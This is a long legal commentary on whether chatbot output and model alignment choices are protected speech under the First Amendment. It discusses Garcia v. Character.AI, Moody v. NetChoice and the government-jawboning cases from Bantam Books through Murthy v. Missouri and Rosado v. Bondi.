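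The rock is a poor comparison because a state that forbids chatbots to discuss abortion pills is trying to stop people from learning something, and a city that removes a rock usually is not. A right to listen explains what is wrong with such a law without requiring a court to identify the author of each sentence. It is therefore probably the best argument for protecting chatbot output, although *Mandel* suggests that courts may give listeners less protection than speakers.

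The argument was also awkward in *Garcia*. Goldman, who is generally on the company's side, was uncomfortable celebrating a right to receive messages when the listener was a boy who had allegedly become addicted to them. The company was defending its other users, who might lose the characters they enjoyed if Garcia won.

### Does speech need someone who means it?

Atkinson and colleagues have a more basic argument that would defeat all these claims to the output itself:

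- The First Amendment does not protect black cloth, but it protects a black armband that someone wears to protest a war, because the wearer intends a message. Music and source code qualify for the same reason.
- Intention requires sentience and self-awareness, which models lack.
- Developers are capable of intention but do not intend particular answers, and users do not determine them either.
- So no one means the output, it isn't speech, and listeners have nothing to claim a right to.

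Some of their supporting evidence is out of date, such as the claim that models cannot make significant innovations. This does not refute the argument, because a model could produce a brilliant answer that nobody meant.

A more serious problem is that courts already protect works that no one composed piece by piece. In *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), pro-democracy activists sued a Chinese search engine for leaving their writing out of its results in the United States. A federal judge in New York held that the First Amendment protected the results, even though software had selected and ranked them. In *Hurley*, the Boston parade case, the Supreme Court said that a speaker does not need a precise message and gave Jackson Pollock's paintings as an example of protected expression. Barthold points out that Pollock did not know exactly where the paint would land.

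These cases rule out any requirement that speakers know in advance exactly what they will express. But they don't entirely defeat the intention argument, because people still made the expressive choices. Baidu's engineers decided what kinds of pages to favor, and Pollock chose the colors and threw the paint. A chatbot's developer chooses the training data and describes the behavior it wants, but the model composes the sentences. Barthold thinks any human choice is enough, however early in the process, if the result is expressive. This makes it very easy for software to qualify for protection. It is also hard to reconcile with *Vartuli*, since people had also chosen the rules behind Recurrence's trading signals.

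The Colorado clinic offered Conway a different analogy. It argued that the First Amendment, like copyright law, should not protect works without a human author. But the First Amendment covers some things that copyright does not, such as facts and short slogans, including the motto on New Hampshire's license plates.

### Where product liability fits

Even if users have a right to receive a chatbot's replies, some of Garcia's claims could succeed because they do not depend on what the replies said. Conway drew support from a Florida case in which someone hit by a Lyft driver blamed the Lyft app's design for distracting the driver. The trial court in that case treated the app as a product, even though the information in it was not one. Garcia's complaint that Character.AI lacked age checks and reporting tools is similarly about design. The character's last message to Sewell, however, is expression,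 and courts have refused to treat the ideas in games and films as defective products.

Other claims are harder to classify. Garcia complained that some characters insisted they were real people and that the app imitated a person typing. She also objected that no character broke off the role-play when Sewell mentioned suicide. A duty to break off the role-play would depend on what the user had written and would require the chatbot to say something different.

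Goldman calls the distinction between the app and its expression illusory, because no one can describe an app's defects without describing what it does. He faults Conway for not discussing *Angelilli v. Activision*, in which a court in Illinois rejected claims that the game platform Roblox was addictive. The court thought "addictive" just meant that the platform's interactive features were engaging. Goldman also argued that an app cannot be defective for lacking age checks, because the First Amendment forbids the government from requiring them online. The Supreme Court undercut that argument a month later in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), when it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on sexually explicit websites.

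Courts can separate many claims by asking whether the developer could fix the alleged defect and leave the chatbot free to express the same ideas, though Goldman is right that the categories overlap. A developer could add an alert for parents or limit a child's hours without changing what any character says, but stopping characters from telling sad stories would censor them. A brief crisis notice falls in between, since it adds a message but leaves the rest of the conversation unchanged.

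The shooting suits are a harder test of listeners' rights, because the people who died never used the chatbot. Even full First Amendment protection would not make OpenAI immune. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the Fourth Circuit let victims' relatives sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But that publisher had conceded, for its motion only, that it intended to help murderers. OpenAI denies that it could have known what the gunman was planning, so the families would probably need a different theory, such as a defect in how ChatGPT detects threats.

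### What depends on the answer

If output is not speech, officials have much more freedom to dictate it. Barthold imagines a president who requires every model to agree that the 2020 election was stolen. The developer could not object that the order changed its own speech, so it would have to rely on its users' interests. Weak intermediate scrutiny might still stop such an order, but it is a less reliable safeguard than the rule against viewpoint discrimination.

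If chatbot output has full First Amendment protection, many safety duties would be vulnerable to constitutional challenge. Even a rule against encouraging a suicidal child to self-harm would face strict scrutiny, though a narrow version could survive. A general duty to keep chatbots from giving adults "harmful" or "manipulative" answers probably would not survive, because it would restrict much speech that people are entitled to hear.

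In September 2026 Florida's attorney general asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The guardrail request is like asking a court to stop a carmaker from building cars without brakes if ChatGPT's answers are only the behavior of a product. If the answers are protected speech, it looks more like stopping a publisher from preparing its next book until an outsider has set limits on its contents.

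## Moody v. NetChoice: whether shaping a model is an editorial choice

A developer that trains its model to refuse some requests and answer others in a certain way can compare itself to an editor. Editorial discretion is the protected choice of what to include, exclude or arrange in an expressive product, even when other people wrote every word. The leading decision on editorial discretion online is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), which decided two cases about social media.

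### The Texas and Florida laws

In 2021, Texas and Florida passed laws to stop what their leaders saw as censorship of conservatives by large social media platforms. The Texas law covered platforms with more than 50 million monthly users and barred them from removing, demoting or labeling a post because of its viewpoint. Florida's law barred platforms from banning political candidates, demoting posts by or about them, and acting against journalistic enterprises because of what they published. It also required platforms to apply their own rules consistently. Both laws required platforms to give users a reason for removing their posts.

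NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), trade groups whose members include Facebook and YouTube, brought facial challenges to both laws. The Eleventh Circuit kept most of Florida's law blocked because it considered moderation an editorial judgment. The Fifth Circuit sided with Texas and held that moderation was "not speech".

The Supreme Court vacated both rulings in July 2024. All nine justices agreed that the trade groups had not yet made the case for striking down either law as a whole. In a First Amendment facial challenge, a court must determine everything the law covers, decide which applications are unconstitutional, and ask whether those are substantial compared with the constitutional ones. The lower courts had looked almost entirely at Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage, and had not considered how the laws would affect Gmail's filtering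 of messages, customer reviews on Etsy or payments on Venmo. The Court sent both cases back for that analysis.

Justice Kagan's majority opinion then gave the lower courts guidance on Facebook's and YouTube's main feeds, mainly to keep the Fifth Circuit from repeating its mistakes. The platforms publish detailed rules about what they disfavor and write algorithms to enforce them. When they use those rules to decide what a feed displays and in what order, they make expressive choices that the First Amendment protects. Texas's law would have stopped them from removing posts for supporting Nazi ideology or encouraging teenage suicide. Texas wanted to correct what it saw as an unbalanced mix of views on the platforms. The Court held that this interest could not justify the law even under intermediate scrutiny, because a state may not change what private parties say in order to improve the balance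 of debate.

Lawyers dispute how much weight the guidance carries. Justice Alito, writing for three justices, insisted that the only binding holding was that the trade groups had not proved their facial case. Barthold concedes that the guidance was not strictly necessary to the result, but says the Court wrote it to steer the lower courts. The part of the opinion about Facebook and YouTube also had only five votes. EPIC's *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, a commentary from a privacy group, suggests that either Justice Barrett or Justice Jackson could be the swing vote. Barrett's reservations matter more, because she was one of the five and Jackson did not join that part.

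### Newspapers, parades and shopping malls

The majority based its guidance on a line of cases that began with *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974). Florida had required newspapers that criticized a political candidate to print the candidate's reply. The Court struck the law down because choosing what goes into a newspaper is the editor's job, even if a few media companies have enormous influence over public opinion. The parade organizers in *Hurley* let in almost everyone, but excluding the one group whose message they disliked was enough to give them the same protection.

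*Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994) is more useful to governments. Federal rules required cable companies to carry local broadcast stations, and the Court agreed that this interfered with the companies' choice of programming. Three years later it still upheld the rules, because they were meant to preserve local broadcasting for households without cable, regardless of what the stations aired. An editor with a First Amendment claim can therefore lose if the government's purpose is unrelated to the message.

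The Court rejected the claim in two other cases. *PruneYard Shopping Center v. Robins* (1980) let California require a mall to admit people handing out leaflets. *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) let Congress require law schools to give military recruiters access to campus, although the schools objected to the military's hiring policies. The majority in *Moody* explained that neither the mall nor the schools were expressing anything through the activity the law affected. A mall sells space to shops, and a school is "not speaking" when it hosts job interviews. Alito instead thought both cases depended largely on the fact that no one would mistake the leafleters' or recruiters' views for the host's own.

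A chatbot's developer has to show that it is more like the newspaper than the mall, and the answer may vary by function. The Court noted that it might have decided *FAIR* differently if the law had affected what happened in class. Similarly, a model may be part of an expressive product when it explains the causes of a war, but not when it books a dentist's appointment. If a state ordered chatbots to give the case for nuclear power whenever they criticized it, the developer could argue that the order resembled the right of reply in *Tornillo*.

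### Feeds that follow the user and AI that decides

In a footnote, the majority said it was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online" and ignore any independent standard about content. Facebook and YouTube were different because they judged content by standards that did not depend on who was reading. Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* asks whether a feed that mostly follows users' tastes becomes protected as soon as the platform does a little moderation.

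Barrett joined the majority opinion in full but also wrote the concurrence that Judge Conway drew on for her doubts in *Garcia*. Barrett accepted that the First Amendment protects people's decision to exclude certain posts even if software does the deleting. She was unsure whether it also protects owners who "hand the reins to an AI tool" and let it decide what is "hateful", or the use of an algorithm that simply shows users whatever it predicts they will like.

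Barrett left both points as questions, although Conway treated the AI question as closer to an answer. Barrett also asked whether a platform could claim protection for decisions made by executives abroad, since foreign companies located outside the United States have no First Amendment rights. The same question could arise for a foreign developer that sets its model's principles abroad and operates in the United States through a subsidiary.

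Alito raised a broader doubt. He noted that the newspaper editors in *Tornillo* were human, while platforms increasingly use AI to moderate content. He quoted a writer who said that even the programmers don't really understand why their models decide as they do. He asked whether such decisions are as expressive as human ones, but did not say that they aren't.

### What courts have done with the question

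In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit largely refused to block a California law that requires a parent's consent before a platform shows a minor a personalized feed. Judge Ryan Nelson's opinion in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025) relied partly on Barrett. According to MediaPost's *Court Upholds California Restrictions On Social Media Recommendations*, he wrote that an algorithm promoting a platform's own message is probably protected speech, while one that selects posts from users' online activity "probably is not expressive". A court would need evidence from individual platforms to tell the two apart. NetChoice's *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2025) argues that the panel narrowed *Moody* and offered no workable test in its place.

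The Florida case has produced the most direct answer to Barrett so far. Florida told the trial court that algorithms decide what users see, with no human involvement. Judge Robert Hinkle rejected this argument in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida's *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (2026). He wrote that people adopt the standards and build the algorithms that apply them, and that the Supreme Court had protected editorial judgments "influencing" a feed without requiring that they fully determine it. He concluded that the First Amendment covers "mixed curation" by people and AI. In his view, a platform's reliance on algorithms still matters when the court later weighs the government's reasons. A platform that mostly shows people whatever keeps them scrolling might have to accept regulation that a newspaper would not.

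Hinkle still refused to rule for either side without a trial. The trade groups had tried to fix their facial challenge by adding a claim they called as-applied. But it covered all their members' websites when those sites curated users' posts, so he held it to the stricter standard for facial challenges. Atkins reported in *Free Speech Fight Over Fla. Social Media Law Goes To Trial* (2026) that Hinkle sent the case to a trial without a jury in September. The Texas case has moved more slowly. It returned to the trial court, where NetChoice and CCIA's *Second Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) added a challenge to part of a newer Texas law.

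The Eleventh Circuit, which hears appeals from Florida, seems willing to let states regulate platforms with rules that aren't about a message. On October 14, 2026, it allowed Florida to enforce a separate law that bans social media accounts for children under 14. The Free Speech Center's *Fla. wins key ruling allowing it to enforce law* (2026) reports that the court accepted that this law raises First Amendment concerns but thought it was probably content-neutral.

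These rulings suggest that a developer would do better to sue alone, over its own model, than through a trade group. It would also have to show the court how it shapes the model. Alito complained that the platforms wanted protection for algorithms while refusing to disclose how they worked, and a developer that keeps its training methods secret would invite the same complaint.

### From a feed to a model

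*Moody* was about arranging other people's posts, whereas a model composes new text. This difference helps the government because a developer can't assume that its model's output is speech. No one doubted that Facebook posts were speech, since people wrote them, so the Court only had to decide whether arranging them was speech too. The difference also helps the developer, who influences every sentence its model produces, while Facebook doesn't control what its users write. The majority also said that editorial choice is protected whether or not the content comes from third parties.

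The strength of the developer's claim may depend on where it intervenes, because some of its choices affect the model's output much more directly than others.

**Training data.** Barthold starts his argument here. A model tends to reproduce the range of viewpoints in the text it learned from, and he thinks this is why Chinese models train on data that the Communist Party has vetted. But of all the choices a developer makes, this one is the furthest removed from the model's output. Developers gather more text than anyone could read, and much of their sorting, such as deleting duplicate pages, has nothing to do with ideas. Removing racist forums because the company doesn't want a racist model is a better example of editing, and *Hurley* suggests that a few exclusions like this can be enough to count as editing. Even then, under *Moody*, a mandate raises a First Amendment issue only if it would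 alter or disrupt the party's own expression. If a state required developers to add a thousand documents on reactor safety, a developer might be unable to show that a single answer had changed.

**A training constitution** is the nearest equivalent of Facebook's Community Standards. Anthropic published a new one for its model Claude in January 2026, and the D.C. Circuit has drawn on it in the company's dispute with the Department of War. People write these documents, and the judgments in them apply to every user. How closely the model's words reflect those judgments depends on how specific the document is. A principle that the model should not take sides on abortion resembles Barrett's example of people who decide which posts to exclude and let software find them. A principle that the model should be "fair" is closer to her worry about AI deciding what is hateful, because the model has to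 work out what fairness requires. A developer can bring the model's words closer to its own judgment by explaining at length what it means by "fair" and testing whether the model applies it that way.

People who rate a model's sample answers read specific sentences and choose the ones they prefer. But users will later see different sentences, and the training generalizes from the ratings to questions nobody rated. It also matters whose preferences the ratings reflect. Raters who follow the developer's written instructions are carrying out its policy, much as Facebook's moderators do. If a developer trained only on users' clicks on a thumbs-up button, its model would resemble the feeds in the majority's footnote, which give people what they appear to want. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, a business decision like this to please users is probably not expressive.

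**System instructions** are the closest to the output, because the model processes them along with the user's question each time it replies. An instruction never to endorse a candidate is very close to the kind of decision Barrett said the First Amendment protects, even though the model words the refusal. Businesses that build products on a developer's model often write their own instructions. In that case the business is arguably the editor, and the First Amendment claim may belong to it rather than to the developer.

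**Refusal filters.** A filter that blocks a draft answer does what Facebook does when it removes a post, so an order to switch it off would resemble the Texas law. The developer's safety motive makes no difference. Many of the posts the Court said platforms could refuse to carry, such as advice on phony medical treatments, are ones a developer would also block to protect users. But a filter is often a model too, and an instruction to block anything "harmful" would fit Barrett's hypothetical almost exactly. A developer that trained the filter on thousands of examples chosen by its staff could reply that people had decided what to block and the software was only applying their decisions.

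Hinkle's approach would make these distinctions less important at the outset. If human judgments only have to influence the result, nearly every commercial chatbot qualifies for protection, and a court would consider the developer's degree of control when it weighed the state's reasons. That seems more sensible than making all protection depend on a single threshold, since almost every model combines human decisions with behavior that no one planned. But Hinkle is a trial judge whose order does not bind other courts, and the Ninth Circuit appears to require more than influence.

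### Who chose the sentence?

A published training constitution is the developer's best evidence that shaping a model is an editorial choice. The company has announced values, trained a model to follow them, and sold a product that brings them into millions of conversations. If a government ordered it to train on different values, the model's replies would change on every subject those values touch. The Court described the Texas law the same way, saying that it "profoundly alters the platforms' choices" about the views they convey.

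The reply is that nobody at the company chose any particular sentence, and that a user who asks for help with a cover letter thinks of the model as a tool. *Moody* supports the developer on the second point. The majority said that a compiler's protection has never depended on whether audiences attribute each item to it, and that users may in any case attribute the overall message of a feed to the platform. Justice Alito disagreed, but only two justices joined him.

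The first point is harder to answer. Barthold responds that the parade organizers in *Hurley* would have had First Amendment rights even if they had let everyone march, so no choice about a particular message is necessary. This probably goes too far. The organizers won because they had excluded someone, and *PruneYard* shows that a host open to everyone can be left with no claim. A better answer is that *Moody* did not require anyone at Facebook to choose individual posts either. The Court wrote that the posts may come from third parties but "the larger offering is the platform's." A developer can similarly claim the overall pattern of its model's answers as its own without claiming to have written each one.

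This would give the company a strong objection to a law that changes the pattern, such as an order to treat one party more favorably. It would help much less against a lawsuit over a single false statement about a dentist, which the company never intended and would gladly correct.

### The alignment paradox

If protection depends on how much a developer has chosen, a developer that aligns its model more deliberately has a stronger claim against government control of that alignment. A company that spent years deciding how its model should discuss religion, war and suicide would have far more editorial judgment to defend than one that trained a model on scraped text and released it with no further work on its behavior. Even Atkinson and colleagues, who oppose protection, allow that it becomes more likely as a developer directs its model more closely.

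An alignment requirement would be easiest to defend against First Amendment challenges from the developers that do the least to shape their models. This makes some sense for safety policy, because those are often the ones a legislature is worried about. These developers could still invoke their users' right to receive information.

The more serious difficulty is that legal protection does not depend on what a developer has aligned its model to do. A company that carefully trained its chatbot to steer voters toward one party would have as strong a claim as one that trained for neutrality, and perhaps a stronger one, because its message would be easier to identify. Developers would also have a reason to publish lofty principles just to gain protection. Atkinson and colleagues anticipate this and would give no credit for an insignificant filter, since otherwise anyone could turn a product into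 speech with almost no effort.

The paradox also has limits. Much alignment work is deliberate but expresses nothing. Training an agent not to delete its owner's files takes skill and effort, but a law requiring it would not change any message, so the developer would be in the same position as the law schools in *FAIR*. Some developers also try to give a model good judgment instead of detailed rules. They may work just as hard on its values as a company that writes a rule for every topic, but they leave more decisions to the model, which is what troubled Barrett.

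Even the strongest editorial claim only triggers First Amendment review, and the cable companies in *Turner* lost despite having such a claim. A state that required models to resist being used to break into hospital computers could argue, as the federal government did in *Turner*, that its purpose had nothing to do with anyone's opinions. But a state that wanted models to be less liberal or less conservative would be asserting the interest that the Court rejected in *Moody*.

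Legislators who would rather not choose a model's values themselves might require its developer to keep it faithful to the developer's own published constitution, but that requirement could be too vague. Hinkle thought Florida's similar demand for consistent moderation was probably too vague for at least some platforms, because consistency is "often in the eye of the beholder" and the penalties were severe. A constitution full of words like "honest" and "fair" would give a jury even more room to disagree with the company that wrote it.

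## Murthy v. Missouri and NRA v. Vullo: when informal pressure becomes unlawful

Even when officials cannot lawfully order a developer to change its model's political answers, they can still ask, and the company may find it hard to refuse. The Supreme Court first limited such requests in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), which involved paperback novels and men's magazines.

In 1956 Rhode Island set up a Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth. The commission had no power to ban anything, but its members voted on which publications were "objectionable" for people under 18 and sent the titles to distributors. In 1957 they listed 50 magazines and four books, including the bestseller *Peyton Place*, according to Reason's *The Supreme Court Ruled Against 'Informal Censorship' 6 Decades Ago*. The commission reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecution, that the police had its lists,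 and that cooperation would "eliminate the necessity" of a referral. A police officer then visited one distributor to see what it had done, and the distributor stopped selling the books.

Bantam and three other publishers sued. Rhode Island's highest court thought the distributor had been free to ignore the notices, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that he had no real choice, since few people would ignore an official's "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. The state's attorney general had conceded that several of the listed books were not legally obscene, so Rhode Island was suppressing books that adults had a right to buy.

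The commission threatened the distributor, but the publishers brought the suit. Most jawboning cases since then have also involved pressure on an intermediary, so the speaker has to prove what happened between two other parties.

### The regulator and the insurers

The leading modern case is the Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which can investigate and fine insurers and refer them for prosecution. In 2017 she began investigating Carry Guard, an insurance policy that the NRA offered its members. The policy covered some intentional crimes committed with a gun, and New York law forbids such coverage.

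In February 2018 a gunman murdered 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. According to the NRA, Vullo met with executives of the insurer Lloyd's later that month and raised technical violations in the market, many of which had nothing to do with the NRA. Other groups, including the state bar association, offered similar policies. Vullo allegedly said that her department would be less interested in these violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups, and Lloyd's agreed. In April she sent insurers and banks letters encouraging them to review their ties to the NRA and manage the "reputational risks". Lloyd's and two other companies eventually paid fines totaling more than $13 million and agreed never to provide NRA-endorsed insurance programs, even lawful ones.

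The Second Circuit dismissed the NRA's suit. It thought the letters were ordinary government speech and the Lloyd's meeting was ordinary law enforcement. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the lower court had looked at each event in isolation. A plaintiff has to allege conduct that someone could reasonably understand, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress the plaintiff's speech. The Court endorsed four factors that lower courts use to tell coercion from persuasion:

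- Tone and wording. The Rhode Island commission had phrased its notices "virtually as orders". Polite wording doesn't settle the matter, though, since the Second Circuit had found Vullo's letters even-handed and still got the case wrong.
- Regulatory power. A stern letter from a federal prosecutor worries a New York group more than one from an out-of-state school board. But an official can coerce without direct power over the recipient, as the commission did.
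- How the recipient understood the message. Minutes of a Lloyd's board meeting recorded the view that Vullo's investigation had turned guns into a regulatory and legal matter for the company.
- Any mention of consequences. A threat can be implicit, and an offer of leniency counts too. The Court saw no difference between "comply or I'll prosecute" and "comply and I'll look the other way".

Justice Gorsuch wrote separately to warn judges against treating these factors as a checklist.

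Vullo argued that she was pursuing real violations. The Court accepted that she could enforce insurance law against the NRA's partners, but not in order to punish the NRA's advocacy. The same limit would apply to an attorney general who finds that a chatbot company broke a valid child safety law. The attorney general can sue the company, or settle on terms that protect children, but can't offer to drop the matter if the company makes the chatbot's answers more favorable to the governor.

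Justice Jackson added that coercion violates the First Amendment only if it infringes someone's speech rights, since governments coerce people whenever they enforce a law. She thought the NRA's case fit better as a retaliation claim, because an insurance policy isn't speech. Her distinction is relevant to AI developers because some of what officials want from them, such as an agent that asks before spending its owner's money, has little to do with speech.

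The Court had to assume that the NRA's allegations were true. It also left open whether Vullo had qualified immunity, which shields officials from damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. In 2025 the Second Circuit held that she did, which shows that a plaintiff can win a unanimous Supreme Court ruling on the law and still recover no damages from the official.

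### Room for honest persuasion

*Vullo* leaves officials free to criticize speech and to ask companies not to carry it. Volokh told the Senate that such requests can help the companies that receive them. An intelligence official might warn a newspaper that a story will get a source killed and ask it to leave out a detail. The police might explain that a broadcast would tip off a suspect. An official accused of misconduct in a forthcoming op-ed might send the editors evidence that the op-ed is wrong and ask them not to run it. Editors would often want this information, and a rule against asking would keep it from them.

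Two appeals cases collected in Volokh's *The Future of Government Pressure on Social Media Platforms* (2024) show how small the difference between a lawful and an unlawful request can be. In 1980 the head of New York City's welfare agency urged department stores not to sell a board game that mocked people on welfare. He had no enforcement power over the stores, and the Second Circuit found his request lawful. Years later Staten Island's borough president wrote to a billboard company about an anti-gay sign. He mentioned the "substantial economic benefits" the company derived from its billboards there and asked it to call his legal counsel. The same court held that a jury could find an implicit threat in this letter.

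Volokh would not give officials the benefit of every doubt. He borrows a rule from labor law, under which an employer may argue against a union, but courts consider that employees depend on the employer and will listen for hints. Regulated companies listen to their regulators in much the same way. He thinks a disclaimer in officials' emails would not be nearly enough to dispel a serious concern about coercion. He leaves open whether courts should treat a systematic program of requests differently from occasional requests.

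An election official who tells a developer that its chatbot is giving out the wrong polling hours would be acting lawfully under almost any version of the rule. So would a public health agency that sends developers its latest vaccine data, unless it also hints at consequences for ignoring it.

### The contacts with social media platforms

The Supreme Court decided *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) four weeks after *Vullo*. The case concerned a much larger pressure campaign. During the pandemic, Biden White House officials pushed Facebook, and to a lesser extent Twitter and YouTube, to suppress vaccine misinformation. One official, frustrated with Facebook, wrote, "we have been considering our options on what to do about it." The White House also publicly raised the possibility of changing antitrust law and Section 230, the statute that shields platforms from most liability for users' posts.

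Other contacts were milder. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) flagged misleading claims, and platforms often asked it to check facts. The FBI warned platforms about foreign influence campaigns. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) forwarded other people's reports of election falsehoods, usually stating that it would not reward or punish a platform for its response.

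Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued. On July 4, 2023, a federal judge in Louisiana barred a large part of the executive branch from urging platforms to remove protected speech. The Fifth Circuit narrowed the order but agreed that the government had probably broken the law. Under its test, a platform's decision counts as the government's if officials coerced or "significantly encouraged" it. Officials coerced a decision if they suggested that punishment would follow a refusal. They significantly encouraged it if they exercised active, meaningful control over it, for example by becoming entangled in how the platform made it. The court found that the White House, the Surgeon General's office and the FBI had probably coerced platforms, and that the CDC and CISA had only significantly encouraged them.

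### Why the plaintiffs lacked standing

The Supreme Court reversed 6–3 without deciding whether that test was right or whether anyone had been coerced. It held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the requirement that a plaintiff show an injury caused by the defendant that a court can remedy. Because they wanted an injunction against future pressure, they had to get through several steps:

1. Connect a specific official to a specific restriction. The official must have pressed a particular platform about a particular topic before it restricted the plaintiff's posts on that topic. LinkedIn had restricted one plaintiff, a doctor, but there was no evidence that the White House had ever contacted LinkedIn.
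2. Rule out the platform's own reasons. Facebook had announced stricter COVID-19 rules before the White House began contacting it, and platforms sometimes told officials that a flagged post broke no rule.
3. Show that the injury is likely to happen again. This depends on whether officials were still applying pressure when the plaintiff sued.
4. Show that an injunction would help. If the pressure has stopped and a platform keeps its policy anyway, an order against the officials changes nothing.

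Jill Hines, an activist against mask and vaccine mandates, came closest to showing standing. Facebook deleted one of her groups in July 2021, three months after a White House official had suggested that it stop recommending groups with a history of vaccine misinformation. But the suggestion did not concern deleting groups, and Facebook replied at the time that it had already stopped recommending health groups. It had also begun limiting the reach of Hines's pages in October 2020. The Court was willing to assume that she had traced a past injury to the government, if only barely, but she still lost because the White House's contacts about COVID-19 had become rare by the time she joined the suit in August 2022.

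The plaintiffs also claimed a right to hear people the platforms had silenced. The Court called this theory "startlingly broad" because it would let any user sue over anyone else's censorship. To sue, a listener needs a concrete, specific connection to the speaker.

Justice Alito, dissenting with Justices Thomas and Gorsuch, accused the majority of raising the standard of proof. The plaintiffs had already obtained a record of more than 26,000 pages, so more access to documents may not be enough for future plaintiffs to meet that standard. In August 2024, two months after the ruling, Mark Zuckerberg told Congress that the government's pressure on Facebook had been wrong and that he regretted not being more outspoken about it. His statement would have helped the plaintiffs show that Facebook felt pressure, but he did not say who was behind the restriction of any particular post.

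The majority had good reason to insist on details, though. The trial judge had cited a "streamlined process for censorship requests" at Twitter that was actually a portal for reporting problems such as an account impersonating President Biden's granddaughter. The Fifth Circuit's injunction also covered platforms the plaintiffs didn't use and topics they had no plans to discuss.

The case then went back to the lower courts. The Trump administration later took over defending the suit, though Trump had condemned Biden's jawboning. In March 2026 it agreed to a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, limiting its dealings with tech companies, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Because the parties settled, there is still no binding ruling on whether the Biden administration's contacts were unlawful.

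### The ruling against Bondi

The next major test involved the Trump administration's conduct. Kassandra Rosado ran "ICE Sightings – Chicagoland", a Facebook group where people posted about Immigration and Customs Enforcement. It had nearly 100,000 members, according to Techdirt's *Court To Bondi* (2026). Kreisau Group made Eyes Up, an app for sharing videos of the agency's activity. In October 2025, Facebook disabled the group and Apple removed the app. Rosado and Kreisau sued Pam Bondi, then the attorney general, and Kristi Noem, then the secretary of homeland security.

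On April 17, 2026, Judge Jorge Alonso ruled that they had standing and would probably win. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Government Likely Violated First Amendment* (2026) reprints his main reasons. Their proof was better than that of the *Murthy* plaintiffs in three ways:

- The platforms had already looked at the content and allowed it. Out of thousands of posts in Rosado's group, Facebook had removed only five posts and comments, and had told her that these didn't count against the group. Apple had reviewed and approved Eyes Up in August. In *Murthy*, the platforms had been restricting similar posts before officials contacted them.
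- The platforms changed their minds immediately after officials contacted them. Hines could not even supply dates for some of her restrictions.
- The officials took credit. Bondi announced that Facebook had removed the group "following outreach" from the Justice Department. She also told Fox News that "we reached out to Apple today demanding they remove the ICEBlock app", another app that tracked immigration agents.

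Judge Alonso's finding of coercion is more open to dispute. Bondi and Noem said that people were using the group to target agents and publish their personal details, and Noem threatened to prosecute people who did that. Neither official said the government would prosecute Facebook or Apple. Alonso acknowledged no direct threat but found "intimations of a threat", relying on the Seventh Circuit's ruling against a sheriff who had pressed credit card companies to stop serving the website Backpage. Bondi's boast about Apple named ICEBlock, so the evidence for Eyes Up was somewhat less direct. The government could have argued that some of the posts were unprotected, but Volokh notes that it didn't.

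Alonso's May 5 injunction is much narrower than the one in *Murthy*. The *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) barred the defendants from pressuring Facebook over this group or Apple over this app, formally or informally, and required them to notify both companies of the order. The notice gives the companies a reason to reconsider, although the court did not order them to restore anything. On August 4, Alonso refused to dismiss the case, and the parties were gathering evidence in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Rosado v. Bondi*.

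The ruling shows that plaintiffs can satisfy *Murthy*, but these plaintiffs could point to officials' own descriptions of their demands on television and social media. An official who makes the same demand in a private phone call and never mentions it publicly will be much harder to sue.

### Why courts enforce the rule badly

In *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* (2026), the law professor Lakier argues that judges have underprotected speech. Before *Vullo*, many lower courts asked whether the pressure was strong enough to "overwhelm the private party". Lakier thinks this test ignores how businesses behave, because a company that depends on regulators and cares little about a particular speaker will often give in to pressure that a judge would consider mild.

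She reads *Vullo* as a categorical rule against evading the Constitution. Under this rule, officials may never deliberately use threats or promised benefits to suppress speech that they could not suppress directly, however small the threat or benefit and whether or not it works. She wants courts to apply this rule when they decide which officials are capable of coercion and what kinds of threats count. She also wants legislatures and executive agencies to make it easier for people affected by jawboning to get into court, because she expects that many cases will never reach a judge.

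*Vullo* gives this reading considerable support. The Court asked how someone could reasonably understand the official's message, and it treated a promise of leniency as equivalent to a threat. But it also said it was not breaking new ground, and it kept the recipient's reaction as a relevant factor. A lower court could cite those passages to justify continuing much as before.

*Murthy* is the larger obstacle. Under Lakier's rule, an official breaks the law by threatening a platform, even if the platform ignores the threat. But in that case the speaker loses nothing and probably has no standing to sue, so the stricter coercion rule does little for that speaker.

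Lakier thinks the current administration has used financial and regulatory threats more aggressively than any before it. She thinks the Biden administration's pressure campaign also endangered free speech, though it was less novel than critics claimed. Calvert (2026) points out in *Online Speech and Jawboning Hypocrisy* that President Trump, on his inauguration day, condemned the kind of pressure that Bondi and Noem later used.

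### What a statute could add

Lawmakers from both parties put forward an anti-jawboning bill in 2026. How much any such law would help depends mainly on its remedy.

The Court said in *Murthy* that if the plaintiffs had sought damages, tracing their past injuries to the government would have been "the whole ball game", so they would not have needed to predict what officials would do next. But damages are hard to get from federal officials. A federal statute lets people sue state and local officials for violating their constitutional rights, but no equivalent statute covers federal officials. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court held that people cannot sue federal officers for damages over First Amendment retaliation unless a statute allows it.

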